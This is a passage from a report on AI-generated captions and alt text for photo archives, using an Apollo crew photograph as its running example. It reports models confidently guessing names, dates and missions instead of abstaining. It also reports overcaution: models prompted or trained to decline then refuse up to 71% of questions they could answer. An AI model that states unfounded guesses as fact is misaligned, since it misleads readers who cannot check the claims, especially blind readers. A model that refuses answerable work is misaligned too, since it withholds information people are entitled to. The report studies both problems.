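| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Name the crew |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Name the crew |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Leave the name out |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Leave the name out |

A captioning model can also write something less specific. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful response in which its confidence is at least some threshold, t. In an invented example, a model gives the Apollo 12 crew a probability of 60%, the Apollo 10 crew 25%, and all the other Apollo crews together 14%. If t is 75%, the model could write "the crew of Apollo 10 or Apollo 12", which is 85% likely to be right. If t is 90%, it would have to write "an Apollo crew".

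All of this assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. If it gives 95% confidence to names that are right only 60% of the time, its expected score is a gain of 0.8 points per name, but its actual score is a loss of 0.6. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) found such overconfidence in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers added the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question. The models abstained more often when the penalty for errors was higher, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, which is what they would have scored by abstaining every time.

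### How much current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. It asks text questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering, not questions about images. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate", which is really a rate of guessing:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

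Models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer when they can't give the right one. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess, so the guessing rate differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. The table uses the October results to estimate that share and shows how the models would rank with a penalty of 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer. The share of right answers for Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its guessing rate and its published net score (right answers minus wrong ones).

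| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | About 2% | 46 | About 42 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | About 5% | 54 | About 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | About 65% | About 17% | 48 | About 13 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers of the three, so it would rank first if there were no penalty for errors, but last by a wide margin with a penalty of 3 points.

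Part of Argon's lower accuracy may come from its caution, because a model that doesn't guess misses the answers it would have guessed correctly. Argon got 50% right on an earlier version of the test, 5 points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 less than GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). But less guessing doesn't always mean fewer right answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate was 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, and that GPT-6 Astra was also slightly more accurate.

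A cautious model can be useful even if it has learned fewer facts. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, suggests that such models may suit systems with search tools, because a model that detects when it lacks a fact can search for it.

These rates may not carry over to photographs. A text question normally names its subject, but a captioning model has to recognise the subject first. A request for a caption also doesn't specify which facts to include, so the model has to choose whether to attempt a name or a date.

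### Prompts, catalogue data and hedges

The simplest remedy is a prompt that forbids speculation, but models differ in how well they follow one. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 language models on 200 invented microbe names each, with a prompt that allowed the answer "NA" for unknown species. In 33.6% of cases, the models still chose a category for how much is known about the nonexistent species. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, both small models.

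Instructing a model to abstain can reduce guessing about images, but it can also make the model refuse questions it could answer. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, using questions paired with a blank or wrong image. Without such an instruction, the model answered 44.7% of them as if the image were the right one. An instruction to abstain when necessary cut this to 7.0%, but the model then also refused 38.0% of questions that came with the right image. Making it first decide whether the image supported the question cut answers to questions with blank or wrong images to 0.8%, but raised refusals of questions with the right image to 71.4%.

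An instruction can also make the problem worse. When Ahmed and colleagues told the same model to answer directly, it gave confident answers to 89.9% of the questions with blank or wrong images. An archive might unintentionally have the same effect by asking for a short caption with no comments. In the *Mirage* experiments, even telling models to rely on the visual evidence made them describe missing images more often.

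Supplying catalogue data makes some guesses unnecessary. A model that receives the entry for S69-58881 can copy the mission from it, much as the models in the Basel study could copy names and years. But errors in the record pass into the caption, and this approach doesn't help with uncatalogued photographs. Nor does it remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a web search fails, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess. A model that receives a date but no photographer may likewise invent a photographer.

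Hedged wording, such as "probably the Apollo 12 crew", keeps a likely name and warns the reader. It is informative only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. If the model writes "probably" before every name, the reader can't tell which names are likely to be wrong. In the Plum Island test, Gemini hedged one reading of an abbreviation but not a conflicting one. Someone copying the name into a catalogue field can also leave out the hedge.

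A broader statement is more likely to stay accurate when people copy it. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". Similarly, "about 1969" would be true of both the Apollo 10 and Apollo 12 photographs, while "probably 18 May 1969" is still misleading for one of them. Exact percentages would be more informative than "probably", but they make awkward prose, as in Kalai and colleagues' hypothetical example of a birthday given with 1/365 certainty.

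### Using confidence to remove answers

Another approach is to estimate how likely each claim in a caption is to be correct and have a program delete the doubtful ones. The model's own stated confidence is a poor basis for this estimate because it can be far too high, as it was in the WorldVQA recognition test.

Comparing repeated answers can provide a better estimate of whether a model knows the answer. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had each of the four models answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the model abstained. This reduced errors for all four models but also reduced accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right.

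With ordinary scoring, a developer would see only the loss of accuracy and might reject the check. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the models did better with the check than without it at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, where abstaining made no sense, the check chose the better of the two answers.)

Like comparing several captions of one photograph, this check misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

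### Training a model to decline

In October 2026 Ahmed and colleagues published a training method that teaches models to decline when they have the wrong image or none. It has two stages:

1. The model sees a question with the right image and several wrong ones. Training adjusts the projector between the image encoder and the language model so that the right image matches the question best.
2. The model sees each question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same subject area and a wrong image from another area. The target is the normal answer for the right image and a refusal for the other three.

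The second stage supplies examples that ordinary training data lacks. The researchers applied the method to ten open models, training some more than once with different random starting points, for a total of 15 trained versions. The models gave confident answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of questions with blank or wrong images before training, and to between 2.9% and 18.1% afterward. Another AI model judged the answers, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it counted too many as confident, so the true rates are probably lower.

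The improvement depended heavily on what was wrong with the image. The table gives the averages for four trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image supplied with the question | Confident answers before | Confident answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different subject area | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same subject area | 37.5% | 24.4% |

The last row is closest to the problem of the Apollo crews. A trained model can easily detect that it was given a chest X-ray instead of a document, but it still often accepts the wrong chest X-ray.

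However, the models also refused more questions when they had the right image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the refusal rate on these questions rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% across four versions, which ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. The two versions of InternVL3-8B differed even more, with one refusing 6.2% and the other 44.3%. The second version had the lowest rate of confident answers to bad images in the study, but its accuracy on the right images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. After training, developers can adjust how often a model refuses by making the first word of a refusal more or less probable.

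Filters that reject unsuitable images can limit confident answers to bad images as well as the trained model does, but they can only discard answers, not improve them as training can. One of the best filters used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this filter and one trained version both allowed confident answers in 6.0% of cases with bad images. But the trained version answered 45.4% of questions about the right images correctly, compared with 38.4% for the filter and 55.2% for the original model.

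When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the right images, its rate of confident answers to bad images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. An archive that trained a model only on its finished catalogue entries could have the same problem, because every example would show a complete answer. Blurring the right images raised one trained version's refusal rate from 22.2% to 74.8%. Refusing might be sensible if the blur hides a face, but it could leave a collection of old, blurry photographs with very few descriptions.

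The study didn't test whether models leave out names, places or dates that a photograph doesn't show. Its ten subject areas include chest X-rays, tissue samples, documents, writing in scenes and video frames. The trained models learned to decline when the image isn't the one the question is about, which is a different skill from leaving out unknown details. For example, S69-58881 is the right image for the question "Which crew is this?", even if the mission patch is illegible and the model doesn't recognise the faces.

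Learning to refuse unanswerable questions may not teach a model to recognize when it has a blank or wrong image. In one control experiment, researchers kept the right images but added unanswerable questions to the training data, with a refusal as the target. The model still gave confident answers to 77.3% of questions with blank or wrong images. Training on blank or wrong images may be no better at teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image. To teach a model to omit crew names, a developer would probably need pairs of photographs in which the same names are legible in one and missing from the other.

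### What developers ask of their models

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the early-2025 version, where "Express uncertainty" is a guideline and avoiding factual errors is a user-level rule, which ranks higher. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that the company's production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

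OpenAI also ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, two of whom work at OpenAI, call this ranking vague. It contains no numbers. If a wrong answer loses 0.01 points, a model should answer when it is more than about 1% sure. If a wrong answer loses 99 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Both penalties fit the ranking, so it doesn't determine whether a model should write a crew's name when it is 60% sure of the name.

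In WorldVQA, most of the commercial models refused too many questions about identifying people to get a score. They apparently refused for privacy and safety reasons. But most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test named the wrong pope rather than refusing.

A rule against identifying people by their faces protects privacy, for instance by making it harder to name a stranger from a snapshot, but it doesn't prevent errors about vehicles, places or dates. If a model removed the three astronauts' names from caption B but kept the rest, the caption would still give the wrong mission, pad and launch date for S69-58881. A reader could then look up who flew on Apollo 10 and find the same three wrong names.

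Such a refusal also doesn't show whether the model recognised Conrad. An archivist who assumed from the missing name that the model was generally cautious might trust the date next to it too much.

### When leaving things out costs too much

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is not useful. A caption that leaves out too much can be little more useful. The software that turned a caption about Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart into "actors attend the premiere at festival" produced a true sentence, but one that would not help anyone searching for either actor. It also doesn't tell a blind reader relying on the alt text who the actors are, whereas sighted readers who know them can recognise them in the picture.

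The scoring rule above ignores this cost because it gives a blank zero points. If a blank costs b points and a wrong answer costs L, answering pays when:

p > (L − b) / (1 + L)

When a wrong name loses 3 points (L = 3) and a blank loses none (b = 0), the confidence threshold is 75%, as before. If a blank loses 1 point, the threshold falls to 50%. Naming the crew with 60% confidence then scores −0.6 on average, which is better than the −1 for leaving the name out. An archive with no staff to research its photographs could reasonably argue that an uncertain name is better than none, because users can find the picture and correct the caption.

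That argument is weaker if users can't tell which names are uncertain. If a name is missing, someone might notice and add it, but a caption with a wrong name looks complete. The wrong name also sends people searching for Stafford to a photograph of Conrad, which people searching for Conrad still won't find.

Much of the useful information lost when a model abstains is lost because the model refuses too much at once. A model that can't identify the crew in S69-58881 can still describe three astronauts in spacesuits leaving a building, and can add "an Apollo crew" if it is confident enough. The trained models in Ahmed and colleagues' study accepted or declined each question as a whole, so their refusal rates don't show how well a model could drop one doubtful name and keep the rest of the caption.

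## How should organisations publish generated descriptions?

If a description mentions four astronauts and the picture shows three, a sighted reader can notice the error, but a blind reader usually has to trust even the claims about what is visible. Organisations that publish generated descriptions therefore need rules that also work for people who have only the text.

### Readers who have only the text

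Research on blind readers began when captioning models made far more mistakes than they do now. In *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with generated captions for the images. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants about errors, and some captions began with phrases such as "I'm not really confident".

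The participants still tended to believe the captions. When a caption didn't fit its tweet, they thought of an explanation that connected them. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton disputed the idea that "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reasoned that the skateboarder might be an older man, and said she would probably have retweeted the picture. She had said she trusted the captions only 50% and normally checked pictures with her daughter.

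The researchers then tested different warnings on 100 blind and visually impaired people. Some received captions that stressed confidence ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others received ones that stressed possible error ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). The second wording lowered average trust in captions that fitted their tweets badly from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale, but made no difference to trust in captions that fitted well.

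This effect is small, and it seems to depend on the reader noticing a mismatch. Caption B from the Apollo example would fit into an article about the Moon landings, so a warning would give the reader no particular reason to doubt it. The stated confidence could also be wrong. The captioning system gave 98% confidence to a description of a horse in a green field for a picture of an alligator on a golf course.

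Readers may even prefer a less accurate source because it hedges less. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), 20 blind or low-vision people rated answers that human experts, GPT-4V and Gemini gave to questions about photographs. They found all three sources plausible, with ratings averaging 0.84 out of 1. Sighted people who saw the photographs rated Gemini's answers significantly less correct than the others. In interviews, the blind or low-vision participants said they trusted an answer more when it was detailed and less when it expressed uncertainty. Gemini hedged less often than the experts and GPT-4V, so participants trusted its answers even though they were short.

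### How blind readers look for errors

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people about how they check apps that describe pictures. Many first tried the apps in places they knew. One participant used an app in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Others checked by touch, asked a sighted person or tried a second app.

Touch and familiarity do little to help readers check a description of a photograph from 1969. Background knowledge can help, as it did when a participant in *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught a measurement error without any warning from the system. But few readers know enough about Apollo crews to question a name.

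Some errors also remove the evidence a reader would need to spot them. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study had a document dated "10/01", meaning 10 January, which an app read out as October 1st. A captioning model could make the same mistake with a date on the back of a print, and a reader who receives only "October 1st" can't tell that the original was ambiguous.

Readers may also blame themselves for a caption's errors. According to *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often attributed minor errors to their own camera position or lighting.

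Blind users commonly ask several AI tools as a precaution. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) did this, or asked a sighted person, when the information was important, such as medication labels. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) also reports that blind users combine results from several apps, but that they tend to trust such tools too much.

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that makes it easier to compare generated descriptions. It prompts three models to describe a picture three times each, then summarises where the nine descriptions agree and disagree. Fifteen blind or low-vision people looked for unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images.

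| What participants received | Unreliable claims reported per image | Perceived reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| A list of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| A combined description and summary of differences | 2.62 | 3.93 |

Part of the increase may have occurred because nine descriptions usually contain more errors to find than one. Participants also rejected some correct claims. One flagged a mention of Romania on a map because only some of the models had included it. Even so, most of the claims they reported when using the summary were wrong or impossible to verify from the image.

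Readers who saw only one description had little besides its tone to judge it by. One participant judged a chart description very reliable because it contained no words such as "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors in the study.

An archive could run this comparison and remove the disputed claims before publication, so that readers don't have to. The comparison would still miss any error that all the models share.

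### An imperfect description or none

Without a generated description, many pictures would have none. Muehlbradt and Kane cite a 2018 study in which about 72% of images on the web had alt text, but note that much alt text is empty or only a file name. The Basel history project that Mähr and Twente studied had more than 1,700 media objects online, none with alt text.

*The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences* (2017) cites research in which Facebook's automatic alt text, an early system, helped visually impaired people interpret photographs.

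Descriptions have improved a great deal since then. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. The researchers rated its descriptions 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy on average, compared with 1.96 for an older captioning model in their previous study.

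The app did much worse when participants asked for details. It gave wrong or partly wrong answers to 22.2% of their questions, and to 34.6% of those about text and graphics. Participants still rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. Low ratings typically came from people who had been able to check an answer, such as a participant whose friend saw mould on a cheese after the app had said there was none.

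An inaccurate answer can still have some value. One man asked about the buttons above his plane seat, and the wrong answer he got helped him begin to understand the layout. He said this kind of access could be "really life-changing".

Blind readers disagree about how much risk of error is acceptable. One participant in MacLeod and colleagues' study wanted more information even if some of it was wrong, while another preferred less information that she could pass on with confidence. An archive can partly satisfy both by publishing a generated description of what is visible and leaving out names and dates that have no source. Current models describe visible content best, and it makes up most of what a blind reader is missing.

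### What the accessibility guidelines require

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium, are the main international standard for accessible websites. Criterion 1.1.1 of version 2.2 requires images to have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose", with exceptions such as decorative images. The criterion is at level A, the lowest of three compliance levels.

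The guidelines set no maximum length. They allow machine-written text, don't require it to be labelled, and have no separate rule that someone must verify names or dates. A wrong name arguably fails the "equivalent purpose" test if the picture is there to show who took part in an event. Software that checks websites for compliance can easily find missing alt text, but it generally can't tell that a name is wrong. Caption B would pass such a check as the alt text for S69-58881.

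Empty alt text normally marks an image as decorative, and screen readers skip it, so leaving the text empty isn't a cautious option. A description such as "Three astronauts in spacesuits leave a building" would tell the reader much more without guessing who the astronauts are.

### What organisations do now

Organisations and products differ in how much they generate and how they warn readers. Facebook's early alt text listed objects and scenes instead of using full sentences, which MacLeod and colleagues associate with putting accuracy first. Microsoft's CaptionBot used full sentences and included a confidence rating. Alharbi and colleagues reported in 2024 that commercial apps for blind users didn't include these ratings. Their interviewees disagreed about whether ratings would be useful, since they could save time but would also add more to listen to.

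Products also withhold some information, sometimes inconsistently. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study used an app that imitated popular commercial ones. It would not read names and addresses in some participants' letters, but it read out the full names on others' medical labels.

NASA's page for image S69-58881 has short alt text describing the scene and a separate caption giving the crew, mission and launch. This separation would suit generated text, because a model could write the alt text and the caption could come from records. News agencies could do the same, since their photographers usually supply the names, place and date.

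A Harvard project offers the most detailed example of labelling. In *Institutional Books — Visual Elements*, Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) extracted 22.6 million photographs, drawings, charts and other visual elements from 983,004 digitised library books. They then used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to caption the elements other than decorations and bookplates, and released about 18.5 million captions.

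The model received each image with the text of its page. Its instructions were to describe what was visible, to use the page text only as supporting context, and to choose a general term such as "a person" when unsure. It didn't always follow them. In one case, the image showed only a finger caught in the scan, but the caption described someone demonstrating a soroban, the Japanese abacus that the page was about. Mendez and colleagues say that a later filter removed most such cases.

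They call the captions exploratory, provide them "as is" and advise users to verify the data independently. They also mark the origin of every field in the dataset with a suffix: "_src" for the library's own data, "_gen" for data computed from the scans, and "_exp" for experimental data, including the captions. They don't give an error rate for the captions.

Each caption does come with a score based on the probabilities of its n tokens:

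score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Mendez and colleagues describe the score as a coarse signal, not a measure of accuracy. In an invented example, a caption of 40 tokens that each have a probability of 95% scores 95%. If one of those tokens is instead a guessed name with a probability of 5%, the score falls only to 88%. An average over the whole caption can therefore hide the word that most needs checking.

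### Where a false name goes next

Once a false name is in a catalogue, a search handles it like any other name. Suppose an archive has 100 photographs of Conrad and 100 of Stafford, and a captioning model swaps the names on ten of each. A search for Conrad still returns 100 photographs, but ten of them show Stafford, and ten photographs of Conrad are missing. Users can't detect these errors from the number of results.

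Other websites may then copy the record. They may keep the name but drop the label that marked it as generated, and their copies don't change when the archive corrects the original.

The name can also enter training data. A model may not learn a false claim that appears on only one page, but copies make the claim more common and so more likely to appear in new captions.

Several steps in this process have already happened, though in separate cases. Grok's false account of the photograph from Gaza City spread online and led people to accuse a politician of disinformation. Wrong identifications of Civil War portraits have ended up in family trees. In Basel, an antisemitic phrase probably passed from catalogue data into a generated alt text. Mendez and colleagues released their dataset partly so that developers could train AI models on it, and they hope these models will help libraries describe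 more material. Any errors in the captions could return to libraries through those models, so the "_exp" label is important for developers as well as readers.

### A policy for each kind of claim

An archive can limit these risks by setting a rule for each kind of claim. The following policy would suit a collection of historical photographs.

| Claim | May a model write it? | Source to store with it | Who checks it |
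|---|---|---|---|
| People, objects and actions in view | Yes | The image | Anyone who can see the picture, on a sample |
| Writing on the print or in the scene | Yes, as an exact transcription | A scan of the writing | A cataloguer, for every name and date |
| Names, event and place | Only if copied from a record or a checked transcription | The record number or scan | A cataloguer who has the source |
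| Date | Only if copied, with any uncertainty kept | The record number or scan | A cataloguer who has the source |
| Photographer and copyright | Only if copied from a record or a checked transcription | The log, stamp or contract | Staff responsible for rights |
| Relationships, motives and significance | No | A named author's research | A subject specialist |

A model's guess about a name can still give researchers a useful lead. An archive can keep the guess in an internal field that the public search doesn't cover, and publish the name only when someone has found evidence for it. Reviewers need to see that evidence, because a well-written false caption is hard to spot from the picture alone.

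For S69-58881, a model could write "Three astronauts in spacesuits leave a building, with one in the lead". The names, mission and date would come from NASA's record. If there were no record, the caption could read "Crew and date unknown", which would also invite readers to supply the missing details.

A label should give the source of a claim, such as "Description generated by AI, not checked" or "Names from NASA's record", instead of a general level of confidence. It also has to reach people who use screen readers, who may miss a small icon beside the picture. A long warning on every image could be tiresome, though. Blind participants in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* found GPT-4V's frequent comments on blurry photographs repetitive. A short label on each description, with a link to a full explanation, is a reasonable compromise. The same information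 should be in the data that other websites download.

The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed also wanted a way to challenge results. An archive could put a "report an error" link directly after each description, where a screen reader will reach it, and keep a dated history of changes.

When an organisation corrects a claim, it should also check any claims that depend on it. If someone changes the mission on S69-58881 from Apollo 10 to Apollo 12, the system should also hold back the crew names, launch pad and liftoff time until a cataloguer has checked them. The system should then update the search index and send the correction to websites and datasets that use the record.

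### What 95% accuracy means for a collection

A model that gets 95% of its claims right may sound good enough to publish without review. But a caption contains several claims, and one false claim is enough to make it wrong. If a caption has five claims, each is 95% reliable and the errors are independent, the share of captions with at least one error is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226

That is about 23% of captions, or 22,600 in a collection of 100,000. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. In practice, errors often cluster, because one wrong identification can make several claims false. If all five claims were always right or wrong together, only 5,000 captions would contain errors, but every claim in them would be false. Either way, the collection would contain 25,000 false claims.

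Generating captions costs little. Mendez and colleagues paid $4,441 for about 28.6 million captions before filtering, or roughly 16 cents per thousand. Mähr and Twente's four models cost between about $0.0002 and $0.004 per item, or at most a few hundred dollars for 100,000 photographs. Mähr and Twente recommend treating the results as first drafts for people to review, and that review is the main expense. At two minutes per caption, reviewing 100,000 captions would take one person about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

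The table extends the example to a case where two of the five claims are visible and three are contextual, and where reviewers correct 80% of the errors they have the evidence to detect.

| Policy | Review time | Captions with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all five claims without review | None | 22,600 |
| Review all five against the picture only | 3,300 hours | 16,000 |
| Review all five against the picture and records | At least 3,300 hours | 4,900 |
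| Publish only the two visible claims, without review | None | 9,750 |

Under these assumptions, publishing only the visible claims leaves fewer captions with errors than spending two years checking everything against the pictures. It also withholds about 285,000 true contextual claims along with 15,000 false ones, which is a loss for anyone searching the collection. Copying names and dates from existing records would recover many of the true claims with little effort. Researching photographs without records could take hours each, so an archive would have to prioritise those that matter most to its users.

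An archive can estimate its own error rate with much less work. Checking a random sample of 400 captions would take about 13 hours at the same speed, and would estimate a rate of 23% to within about four percentage points. The sample should include photographs with good records, so that reviewers can check the names and dates, and the archive should count errors separately for each kind of claim. It could then limit generated captions to the kinds of claim with low error rates.
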